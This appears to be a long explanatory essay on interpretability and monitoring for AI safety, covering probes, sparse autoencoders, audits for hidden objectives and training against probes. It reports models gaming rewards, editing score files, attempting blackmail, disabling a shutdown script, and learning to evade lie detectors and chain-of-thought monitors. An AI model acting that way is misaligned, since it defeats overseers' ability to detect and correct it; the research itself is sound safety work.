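The developer should test the probe on mornings left out of the fitting. If it does well, the layer contains information that predicts wet soil, though that information may not be about soil. For example, if every wet-soil morning in the sample fell in March, the probe may be detecting the date. Testing it on wet-soil mornings in other months would expose the mistake.

### When most alarms are false

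A developer might use a probe to monitor a model for cheating. Suppose the model writes 10,000 programs and cheats in 100 of them. The probe flags 90 per cent of the cheats and 5 per cent of the 9,900 honest programs. That makes 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only 15 per cent of the alarms are correct. If the probe flagged every cheat, with the same false-alarm rate, the figure would rise only to 17 per cent.

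In general, if π is the share of programs that cheat, s the share of cheats the probe catches and f its false-positive rate, the share of correct alarms is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

In this example, f would have to fall to about 0.9 per cent for half the alarms to be correct. The developer can lower f by raising the threshold, but the probe then misses more cheats.

Such a probe can still be useful for deciding what to review. A reviewer who read the 585 flagged programs would find 90 per cent of the cheats by reading 6 per cent of all the programs. If a second monitor with the same error rates checked the flagged programs, it would flag about 81 cheats and 25 honest programs, assuming its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's. Two probes on the same layer are unlikely to make independent mistakes. Running the flagged programs on a better set of tests would come closer to an independent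 check.

### Finding concepts without labels

Probes can find only concepts that somebody thought to label. Sparse autoencoders search for concepts without using labels. They are meant to deal with superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has activations at a layer, so each activation helps represent several concepts. One activation in the flood model might rise when the ground is soaked, a gauge is faulty or the month is March.

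A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that expands the activations h into a much longer list of features f, then tries to rebuild h from them:

f = max(0, Wh + b)

ĥ = Df + c

Training adjusts W, D, b and c to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises active features, so that only a few are above zero at a time. Researchers then read the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and guess what it represents. A larger λ leaves fewer active features to interpret but makes the reconstruction worse, and the features don't explain whatever the reconstruction omits.

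A Google DeepMind team led by Neel Nanda spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team's account of its change of strategy, says the team regrets measuring progress by reconstruction, because improvements in it taught them little about what the method was good for. The team had expected probes built from a few sparse autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from models. They were better at finding things nobody had been looking for, such as internal signals of whether a model can recall facts about a given person or thing. When researchers can name a concept in advance, the team now recommends building a labelled dataset.

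### Whether the model uses what it encodes

Even the flood model that forecasts from the date may carry the soil reading through its early layers, and a probe there would find it. So a successful probe can't show which model relies on the soil. To find that out, the developer has to change the activations that encode the soil reading and see whether the forecast changes.

One such intervention, called ablation, removes the part of h that lies along the probe's direction:

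h′ = h − (v·h / ‖v‖²)v

In the example, (5, 3) becomes (4.64, 3.48), which scores 0, so the probe's score no longer indicates whether the ground was soaked. The developer then runs the later layers on the altered activations. If one model's forecasts change a lot and the other's barely change, that is good evidence that only the first relies on this direction. Removing random directions as well is a useful check, because any damage to a network can change its output.

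Ablation can also understate the importance of the information it removes. Later parts of a network sometimes compensate for the loss, which is called self-repair, so an unchanged forecast doesn't prove that the information was unimportant.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes experiments that replace one concept with another in Claude's activations. After Claude silently chose a sport, researchers could see "Soccer" in its activations before it answered. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "Rugby", Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. In another test, researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Replacing "spider" with "ant" partway through the computation changed the answer from 8 to 6, although neither word appeared in the question or the answer.

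A model can use an internal pattern for one task and not for another. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" in its activations with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, Claude said French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Testing only the continuation would have suggested that Claude didn't use the pattern.

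### Reading the words a model is disposed to say

The researchers found these patterns with a method called the Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes in full. At each position in the text, a language model has a list of activations that every layer reads and updates. After the last layer, a fixed matrix U turns this list into a score for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The lens estimates how an activation at an earlier layer will affect those final scores.

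To build it, the researchers calculate how a tiny change to the activations h at a given layer would alter the final activations at the same position and later ones. They average these derivatives over positions and over a thousand texts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The lens then reads any activation h as

softmax(U · norm(Jh))

where norm rescales the list and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The words at the top are those that h tends, across many contexts, to make the model say at some point. Averaging matters because in a single text the activation might lead to a word for reasons peculiar to that text.

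When Claude reads code with a bug that nobody has mentioned, the word "ERROR" appears in the lens. According to Anthropic, patterns of this kind make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed the most active ones, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

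Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether they could change these patterns by training. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on the reflections, which drew on ethical principles. They tested it without interruption on 27 transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. Training reduced its average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score back to 0.22, while the same removal left the original model at 0.25. On a second test of deception, the removal undid only part of the improvement.

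Other interpretations have less support. When the researchers told Claude not to think about something and it did anyway, the word "damn" often appeared in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret this as a sign that the model was monitoring its own thinking, but acknowledge that they have not shown that the failure causes the word to appear. The lens also finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its results in the early layers are mostly unreadable. Nanda has independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

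### Internal checks before release

Laboratories have begun to use such methods when they audit new models. A model may behave well in an audit because it recognises that it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests. Anthropic's researchers then subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, and it misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* notes that the best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and that sparse autoencoders did no better.

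The direction may also have contained something related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it caused the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. Nanda's team doubts this happened but says researchers must check for it. Subtracting several other directions also stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested, but did not lead it to blackmail anyone. The 8 per cent figure therefore shows that the model's good behaviour on the tests was fragile, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use.

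The 2026 work with the Jacobian lens supports the same conclusion by another method. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and discovered that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens before the model had written anything. The model never attempted blackmail in the original test, but it sometimes did after the researchers switched off the patterns related to being tested.

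Anthropic also describes a case from its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The model was asked to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the file that held the score. As it wrote the false values, the lens showed the word "manipulation". A record of the files the model changed would have exposed the edit, so inspection helped more to interpret the act than to detect it.

The lens seemed to add more in a model that researchers had trained to sabotage code. On ordinary requests, even when the code looked normal, the model's activations contained "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of the answer, while an unmodified model's did not. But the researchers already knew this model's goal, which makes such words much easier to recognise as evidence.

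### Searching for a hidden objective

Auditing games remove that advantage. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit the biases of the reward models used in training and to conceal this objective. Four teams with different levels of access then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it. Four teams are too few to separate the benefit of access from the skill of the investigators, and the teams can't repeat the game once they know the objective.

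In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so that they could repeat the game many times. They trained 56 versions of a model with 70 billion weights, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the versions learned their behaviour from example conversations, and the other half from synthetic documents that described it. They then trained every version not to confess, either by teaching it to imitate evasive answers or by using a stricter method that also penalised confessions.

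The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target and usually had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each target and tool.

| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus text for the target to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
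| Chat, plus generated user messages, prompted by a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus forced openings to the target's answers, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering of activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The most successful tools thus needed no access to activations. Internal tools still raised the average success rate on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, from 40.2 per cent with chat alone to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stricter training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on average.

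In one of the better cases, a target was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. The investigator identified this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting with the target. It succeeded 8 times with a sparse autoencoder, because features related to regulation and criticism of government gave it topics to ask about. It succeeded 14 times with a tool that describes activations in ordinary language, but 15 times by forcing the openings of the target's answers, with a helper's suggestions.

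A tool can find relevant evidence and still have a low success rate. For a model that hid its failures by returning the expected test results, a sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and never tested the right idea. Steering models towards honesty, by contrast, made them falsely admit to misconduct, and the investigator wasted time on these leads. A stronger investigator might get more from internal tools, but it might also get more from questioning, so the gap between them could widen or narrow.

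The benchmark is an imperfect guide to real audits because its behaviours were planted. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to plant them leaves unusually readable traces in activations, so behaviour that develops during ordinary training could be harder to find. They also cite a 2025 study by Jordan Taylor and colleagues in which questioning was not enough to identify models hiding their abilities. How well each approach works depends on what a model conceals and how it learned to conceal it.

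### Warning signs before reward hacking

Beigi and colleagues followed models through training to see what changed before the models began to cheat, whereas an audit examines a finished model. They trained seven open-weight models on programming problems whose tests accepted the same three cheats MacDiarmid and colleagues had used. Their main experiments used a model with 14 billion weights. They counted a program as a cheat if it scored at least 80 per cent on the flawed tests and under 10 per cent on the complete ones.

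The researchers looked for a capability they call PRIME (Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation). It has three parts: judging whether a program solves the task, predicting whether the flawed tests will accept it, and explaining how it could pass without solving the task. At each stage of training, they showed the model the same finished programs, asked it about each part, and had two other language models grade the answers from 0 to 5. They also graded the reasoning the model wrote during training and recorded its activations just before it answered their questions.

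The main forecast of later cheating came from the model's answers to the questions, not from its activations. The PRIME score is the share of a fixed set of cheating programs for which the model's answers scored at least 4 on all three parts. It passed 0.35 at about step 124 of training, and cheating became established, at 25 per cent of answers, around step 164. Among versions of the model that cheated less than 5 per cent of the time, those with low PRIME scores were cheating 5 per cent of the time 20 steps later, compared with 37 per cent for those with high scores.

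The activations gave slightly earlier signs than the model's answers. Beigi and colleagues used averages, as in the flood example, to find a direction for each part of PRIME. The three signals appeared at steps 22, 43 and 96, and the corresponding signs in the answers appeared at steps 27, 47 and 103. But the researchers calculated the directions from the model at step 200, when cheating was already common, and applied them to earlier versions. A developer who wanted a warning during a new training run would need directions from a previous run, and would have to check that they still worked.

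The best of the three directions had an AUROC of 0.90 on new examples, meaning that a randomly chosen positive example would score above a randomly chosen negative one 90 per cent of the time. If both groups' scores were normally distributed with the same spread, a probe with this AUROC would catch about 57 per cent of positive cases at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. If 1 per cent of cases were positive, only about one in ten of the cases it flagged would be positive. Beigi and colleagues tracked an average over many programs, which is easier than judging programs one at a time.

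Beigi and colleagues also tested whether the model used these directions. Removing all three lowered the rate of cheating by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions did. The model's accuracy on programming problems without the tests fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. But the removal also reduced the number of programs that passed the flawed tests and part of the complete ones, and increased ordinary failures, so they don't present it as a cure for cheating.

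In another experiment, they switched a model that was cheating 40 per cent of the time to a reward based on the complete tests. The rate fell to 6 per cent within 20 steps and later to 3 per cent, but the PRIME score hardly changed. When they restored the flawed reward, cheating returned to 25 per cent in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The better reward had reduced the cheating but left the model able to resume it quickly.

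A high PRIME score doesn't prove bad intent, since a good software tester could also explain how a program might fool a set of tests. In a comparison of smaller models, a version of Llama with 8 billion weights had the highest score but cheated less than some models with lower scores. PRIME scores also rose along with misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming, but many things change together during training. All these results come from one team, which used programming tasks and three known cheats. Before a developer could rely on the forecasts, other researchers would need to repeat them on other tasks and with cheats nobody had chosen in advance.

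### What a search can miss

A probe for deception may find nothing because the model is not planning to deceive anyone. The model may also represent the plan at another layer, or in a form that no single direction captures. Or the labelled examples may have taught the probe to recognise caricatures of deception rather than real deception. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. This detector could score perfectly on its benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

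More complete explanations reduce this problem but don't remove it. Suppose a model does something dangerous on one input in 100,000. A sparse autoencoder could leave out the computation responsible and still have almost the same average reconstruction error, because that input hardly affects the average. The reporter problem has the same difficulty, because a method has to find information in the model about exactly the cases that people can't label.

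*Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* argues that superposition and the errors of current tools rule out very confident conclusions, even about models that can't deliberately hide their thoughts. It still recommends interpretability as one safeguard among several. A safeguard with frequent errors can be worth having if the others have different errors.

The work and computation required also limit what developers can inspect. A probe takes little of either once somebody has labelled the examples, but a sparse autoencoder requires its own training, and someone has to interpret its features. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the raw output of their sparse autoencoder in several stages before an investigator could use it. Nanda's team says that models designed to be interpretable from the start show no sign of becoming cheap enough for the most advanced systems.

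### Partial or full understanding

The DeepMind team responded to these limits by giving up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda said the most ambitious version of the project is probably dead. The team now chooses tasks that give measurable results and are somewhat relevant to the safety of future systems. It starts with the simplest methods, whether or not they involve a model's internals.

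For example, the team wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems. Inspecting the activations of such a large model would have taken substantial resources, so they first read its chain of thought. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. The team concluded that internal methods aren't inherently more rigorous than questioning, and that either can mislead.

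*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay giving one OpenAI researcher's personal view, defends trying to understand networks fully. It compares partial methods to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, when a programmer using a proper debugger may discover several wrong assumptions at once. The essay also argues that people who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will fail, which matters if future systems differ greatly from present ones.

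Researchers have made progress on small problems. In 2022, they explained a simple language task with a circuit, the part of a network responsible for a behaviour, that contained more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each. The essay says that newer circuits for similarly complex behaviours need only about half a dozen channels and neurons. To test a newer circuit, the researchers replace every activation outside it with that activation's average and check that the behaviour survives. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* explains that the newer circuits come from new models trained to be sparse, and calls the project "a very ambitious bet". The researchers have not yet found comparably simple circuits in the models people actually use. According to the essay, existing methods all score exactly zero on the strictest measures of understanding devised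 so far.

One commenter on the essay doubted that full understanding is possible even in principle, because large models contain too much detail for a person to take in. Looking up only the details relevant to a question doesn't solve this, since they would still have to know that nothing elsewhere in the network changes the answer. The commenter also asked how the ambitious programme differs from the pragmatic one if the aim is just a better-supported answer.

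Another commenter wanted both pragmatic and ambitious work to continue but thought pragmatic methods can ultimately achieve less, because using their signals to improve a model creates an incentive to evade them. Full understanding might let developers find the cause of a fault and correct it directly. Nanda's team agrees that ambitious work should continue as one bet among several, and asks researchers to judge it by its performance on practical tasks.

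## Putting the internals into the reward

A developer with a probe that detects cheating can use it to raise alarms, but can also subtract its score from the reward so that training discourages whatever the probe detects. A reward that depends on internals can distinguish between two models whose answers earn the same external reward. But the probe's score then becomes a training target, which makes it subject to Goodhart's law.

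### The "most forbidden technique"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, stated the main objection in 2022. Training against a detector of bad thoughts partly favours better thoughts and partly favours bad thoughts that are harder to detect. He wrote, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, called the practice "the most forbidden technique" in 2025. His rule is to train only on what a model produces, never on how it got there or on a tool for analysing that process. People need the tool to find out when a model is misbehaving, and he expects such training to ruin it quickly.

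Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes both warnings and agrees that the simple version of such training is almost certainly a bad idea for language models. He would make an exception if interpretability became good enough to detect every problematic thought, which he considers unlikely.

The objection extends Byrnes's point about imperfect overseers to any monitor that misses some cheating, because undetected cheating keeps its full reward. But training may not find such cheating, since it might find a reliable honest method first. The experiments differ on how often that happens.

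### Two ways to lower a penalty

Let c(a) be the penalty that a probe gives to an answer a, and π(a) the probability that the model produces that answer. The expected penalty is the sum of π(a)c(a) over all possible answers. Changing the weights can change both π(a) and c(a), so by the product rule the gradient of the expected penalty is the sum of two averages:

average of c(a) ∇ log π(a) + average of ∇c(a)

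The sampling term, c(a) ∇ log π(a), is the usual policy gradient and makes penalised answers less likely. The activation term, ∇c(a), changes the activations the probe reads, so the same answer gets a lower penalty.

Suppose a model cheats in 30 per cent of its answers, and the probe gives each cheating answer a penalty of 2 and each honest answer 0. The average penalty is 0.6. It falls to 0.3 if the model cheats half as often, or if the model cheats as often as before but the probe gives each cheating answer a penalty of only 1. A developer who watches only the average penalty can't tell which happened.

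Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, use this split to compare three ways of connecting a probe to training:

- An attached probe reads the model in training, and the trainer differentiates through its score, so both terms act.
- A detached probe reads the same activations, but a stop-gradient removes the activation term.
- A frozen probe reads a separate model whose weights never change, often a copy from before training. The trainer runs each answer through that model and scores the activations there.

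A detached probe's readings can still change during training, because the sampling term also changes the weights, which changes the activations. A frozen probe always gives the same text the same score, so training can lower the penalty only by changing what the model writes.

Strictly speaking, a frozen probe is an external reward, because its score depends only on the text. It can use information the original model encoded about a claim or an action, but it can't detect a motive that developed during training and left no trace in the text.

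### Rewarding corrections

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used frozen probes to train a 12-billion-weight model to correct its own false claims. Checking long answers is expensive because a strong language model has to search the web for evidence on each claim. The team used such checks to label a set of examples, then fitted probes to predict the labels from the original model's activations.

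One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates the probability that each is false. If that probability is high, the model decides in a separate exchange whether to keep the claim, retract it or correct it. Two other probes score the retractions and corrections. The reward is the relevant probe's score multiplied by ratings of whether the response is legible and on topic. Scoring a correction this way costs about a ninetieth as much as the original checks.

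Prasad and colleagues argue that a small probe is also less likely than a full reward model to learn the wrong rule from limited data. A large reward model can fit the same labels in many ways, whereas a simple probe has to rely on features that the original model already has.

The complete system was 58 per cent less likely to make false claims than the original model, and did about as well on standard benchmarks. Only 10 of the 58 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer while the model was still writing it, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. For each correction, the system chose the best of 32 candidates.

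When the corrections stayed outside the answer, the reduction was 31 per cent. The untrained model did about as well with the same monitoring probes and inserted corrections. Much of the benefit therefore came from using probes while the model was running, which doesn't require putting them into a reward.

### Training with a lie detector

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied a harder case, in which an undetected lie gets a higher reward than the truth. They built about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question and two answers. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. One answer admits the incident and the other denies it.

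They fitted a probe on 5 per cent of the examples and used it to help label the rest. The scheme imitates a company with cheap raters, who prefer lies they don't notice, and expensive raters, who review whatever the probe flags. A truthful answer is worth 1 point, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. If the probe catches a share d of all lies, lying earns on average

2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d

This is less than 1 whenever d is more than a third. At the weakest setting that Cundy and Gleave report, the probe caught about 35 per cent of lies. If it missed lies at random, honesty would score roughly the same as lying at that setting and clearly higher at stronger ones. But a model that told only the lies the probe misses would earn 2 points every time.

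GRPO sometimes produced models that evaded the probe, with deception rates above 85 per cent. It produced honest models if the probe caught enough lies, or if the KL penalty held the model close enough to its honest starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of labelled pairs, kept deception below 25 per cent at realistic detection rates. With DPO, the model doesn't try out new answers during training, so it has less chance to discover which lies are rewarded.

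The probe affected only the labels, and no gradient passed through its score. Removing the activation term therefore doesn't guarantee honesty. Cundy and Gleave also counted an answer as deceptive only if it directly contradicted the background facts, so their deception rates exclude subtler ways of misleading people.

### A penalty for opening a forbidden file

Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire report more encouraging results. They trained a model with 9 billion weights on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range that contained the target. They put the exact number in a file and instructed the model not to open it. The model could also learn to find the target without the file, because it was always the lowest number in the range. A correct answer earned 1 point on the first attempt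 and slightly less on later ones.

Ordinary GRPO raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15 per cent to 100 per cent within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. The team then subtracted a penalty from the reward, based on a probe for forbidden actions. Attached, detached and frozen probes all suppressed file opening within about ten updates, and by the end of training the model solved 96 to 98 per cent of the puzzles honestly.

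A penalty based on a random direction in the activations made no difference, so the effect depended on what the probe detected. Discarding the attempts that opened the file, instead of penalising them, worked in only one of three runs.

The effect carried over to a chess task that none of the models had trained on, in which another forbidden file contained the best move. The original model opened this file in 30 per cent of 512 puzzles and solved 26 per cent honestly. After ordinary training on Countdown, it opened the file in 99 per cent of puzzles and solved 1 per cent honestly. Models trained with a probe penalty opened it in at most 0.4 per cent. They solved between 48 and 60 per cent honestly if the probe had run on their own activations, and 71 per cent if it had run on a frozen model's activations.

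The researchers then checked whether the original probe could still recognise the forbidden action. They ran a fixed set of the starting model's attempts through each trained model and applied the probe to the activations. After training with an attached probe, the original probe's accuracy fell from 98 to 57 per cent, where 50 is chance. After training with the other methods, it stayed between 87 and 90 per cent. A linear probe refitted to each trained model was 97 to 98 per cent accurate, so the information was still there, but a developer who kept using the original attached probe would have missed most of it.

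In a second experiment, the team trained two chat models to refuse harmful requests, using a probe for harmfulness. With an attached probe, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates. When the same probe supplied a reward without a gradient through its score, the AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. In a more direct test, the team started with a frozen probe and added an attached one, which lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.67 in one model and from 0.84 to 0.74 in the other. This is good evidence that the activation term caused the drop.

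Training with a frozen probe reduced the average harmfulness score from about 0.7 to 0.01, but the models also refused 14 to 20 per cent of harmless requests. With much longer training, their answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the probe scored as harmless. The probe still worked, but a high reward no longer meant that the model was a useful assistant. The harmfulness experiments used only one run per setting, compared with three for most of the Countdown results.

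### Penalising what a model relies on

A probe penalty can also target how a model uses a concept, without discouraging the model from representing it. In the flood example, a developer could let the model represent the date but penalise it for basing its forecast on the date. If s is the forecast, h the activations at some layer and v the direction that encodes the date, one such penalty is

(v · ∇s(h))²

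where ∇s(h) describes how the forecast changes as each activation changes. The penalty is zero when a small movement along v leaves the forecast unchanged.

Fel and colleagues tested this on photographs of land birds and water birds. In the 2,066 training pictures, every land bird appeared against land and every water bird against water, so a model could classify them all correctly from the background alone. Ordinary training gave 51.6 per cent accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Penalties for using the background raised this to between 93 and 97.7 per cent. The penalty written above also left the background easy to read from the activations.

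No external reward computed on the training pictures could have distinguished these models. The extra information came from pictures of 64 other birds, each shown against both backgrounds, which the researchers used to find the direction v. They still had to know that the background was the problem.

To relax that requirement, they had an AI agent look for suspicious features in a model that diagnoses collapsed lungs from chest X-rays. In the training images, every patient with a collapsed lung also had a chest drain, the usual treatment. Accuracy on the worst-performing group was 33.3 per cent after ordinary training and 56.0 per cent after training on balanced images. Penalising the model for relying on features the agent selected matched or exceeded the balanced result in several cases, and nobody had to label the drains to find the direction.

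### When penalties fail

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that simple penalties often fail. They trained a model with 4 billion weights in three environments and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. In the coding environment, the model could replace the function that tested its program. In the medical environment, it could earn half a point by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In the third, it wrote short biographies, and the reward put extra emphasis on the number of facts, true or not.

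The experiments used two kinds of monitor, a detached probe and a larger language model that judged the answers. In the coding environment, most runs ended in reward hacking even with a penalty from one of these monitors. The models learned to give answers that the monitors misjudged. In the runs with a probe, this began with errors the probe already made. Later, after hacking had become common, the probe's readings of the activations also became less reliable, even though the activation term had been removed.

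Wong and colleagues compared these monitors with artificial ones, made by randomly reversing some of the correct labels. Artificial monitors with 70 or 90 per cent accuracy did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. When errors are random, no style of cheating escapes detection more often than another, so the policy gradient has no pattern to reinforce.

The rewards in the coding environment help explain the results. A program earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for being valid Python, and a flagged answer lost 3 points. A successful hack earned 3.5 before any penalty. With a monitor that was 90 per cent accurate, its expected reward was therefore

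3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

When hacking began to spread, the model could solve about 35 per cent of the problems honestly. Allowing for false alarms on 10 per cent of these attempts, an honest attempt earned about

0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

The same calculation with the error rates that Wong and colleagues measured before training gives a less favourable result for the real monitors:

| Monitor | Hacks flagged | Other answers flagged | Expected reward for hacking | Expected reward for an honest attempt |
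|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Language model judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

The probe missed so many hacks that hacking would have raised the model's reward even if the model had never adapted to the probe. Part of the failure was therefore due to the probe's low sensitivity. But by the same calculation, the artificial monitor with 70 per cent accuracy should have done worse than the judge, because it flagged about as many hacks and far more honest answers. It did no worse, which suggests that the pattern of a monitor's errors matters as well as their number.

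Honest attempts also earn more reward when the problems are easier. If the model could solve 49 per cent of the problems, an honest attempt under the 90 per cent monitor would earn 1.67. Even without a monitor, the model hacked in only 60 per cent of runs on an easier set of problems, compared with all runs on the standard set.

Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking but also changed the probe's readings more. In the strongest setting, 40 per cent of runs collapsed into useless answers that the probe didn't flag. Dropping flagged answers from training kept the probe's readings from changing, but the model could still learn hacks that the probe missed. Even when the researchers used perfect labels to drop every successful hack, 4 of 10 runs ended in hacking. The model could still learn from answers that replaced the test function but also solved the problem.

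Combining several changes worked better. In the medical and biography environments, the researchers made the monitors more sensitive and used easier tasks. They also either used a more capable judge or dropped the answers that the probe flagged instead of penalising them. In the medical environment, the improved judge and the improved probe each reduced agreement with wrong diagnoses by more than 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the flaw. In the biography environment, the judge reduced hacking by 86 points, but the probe reduced it by only 9. No method eliminated hacking in every setting without some loss of performance.

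### Why the results differ

The Countdown experiment gave the model an easier honest alternative than the coding environment did. Once the model learned that the target was the lowest number in the range, it could earn nearly the full reward without opening the file. In the coding environment, by the calculation above, an honest attempt would have had to succeed about 59 per cent of the time to earn as much as hacking under the probe, but the model was succeeding about 35 per cent of the time.

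The probes also had to detect different things. Opening a named file is a single, recognisable action. Fel and colleagues fitted one version of their probe on forbidden and permitted actions by the original model, and another on examples of cheating in software tasks. Wong and colleagues fitted their standard coding probe on examples of deception and sycophancy from other settings. When they fitted it on hacks from earlier coding runs, it prevented hacking in every repeat of those runs. It also suppressed hacking in runs with new seeds, although its readings still became less reliable there.

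Wong and colleagues point out that many earlier studies ran their probes on frozen copies, which protects the probe's readings. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because Fel and colleagues also stopped the peeking with a detached probe on the model in training. Training length may also matter, since Wong and colleagues trained for 400 steps, while the Countdown probes were tested after 150 updates.

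The two papers agree more closely on detached probes than their main results suggest. In Countdown, the original probe lost 8 to 11 points of accuracy even without the activation term. The test also used the original model's attempts, so it couldn't measure how well a probe would recognise new forms of cheating that training might produce. Nobody has yet varied the honest alternative, the probe's data and the length of training separately in one environment.

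### Penalties on written reasoning

Developers can also penalise a model's chain of thought, which is easier to read than its activations. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2025. According to Cundy and Gleave, a monitor checked a model's reasoning during reinforcement learning and penalised plans to hack the reward. The reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor. Wong and colleagues cite the work as evidence that such penalties can make the reasoning less informative without stopping the hacking.

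The monitor in this case reads text, so only the sampling term acts, as with a frozen probe. But a frozen probe that reads a program is reading what the developer cares about, while a chain of thought only accompanies the program. If the penalty applies to stated plans to cheat, a model can leave the plan out, still cheat, and earn the full reward.

One precaution is to hide the reasoning from whatever computes the reward. OpenAI does this in deliberative alignment, a method that trains models to reason about safety rules. In its reinforcement learning stage, the grader sees the answer but not the chain of thought. This removes the direct pressure on the reasoning, but the policy gradient still reinforces the reasoning that precedes a well-rewarded answer, and a reward for outcomes provides no incentive for readable reasoning. Wong and colleagues also cite work by Jacob Drori and colleagues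 which suggests that penalising outputs alone can make the chain of thought less informative.

### Whether to study such training

Nanda (2026) argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that researchers should find out how well these methods work, but does not claim that developers should already use them on frontier models. Some goals, such as doing something for the right reasons or behaving well for some reason other than being watched, may be easier to specify through internals than through behaviour.

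Nanda also sees no fundamental reason to treat internals differently from behaviour, since all training optimises an imperfect proxy for what developers want. By convention, developers accept training on behaviour, reject training on the chain of thought and mostly ignore internals. He thinks that whether to train on internals depends on facts that nobody has established.

He suggests that a penalty has to be very robust only if a model can't do well on the task without defeating it. If good behaviour would do nearly as well, the penalty only has to make the alternatives slightly less attractive. Countdown fits this account, since the model would lose little by giving up the forbidden file.

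The strongest reply is that developers need a test they haven't trained on. If they train on behaviour, they can still check the chain of thought, and if they train on that, they can still check the internals. If they train on the internals and the bad behaviour disappears, they may have no independent way to tell whether it is gone or hidden. One critic of Nanda's essay added that companies tend to use a useful method until somebody proves it harmful, and that they should have to show it is safe first.

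Nanda answers that interpretability includes many tools, and that breaking one need not break the others. Fel and colleagues' results with refitted probes support him. But Wong and colleagues found that monitors can share weaknesses. In three runs, accuracy fell by 43 per cent for the judge used in training and by 30 to 34 per cent for three judges not used in training. So a second monitor isn't independent of the first just because nobody trained against it. These judges read text, though, so the result doesn't show that probes fail together.

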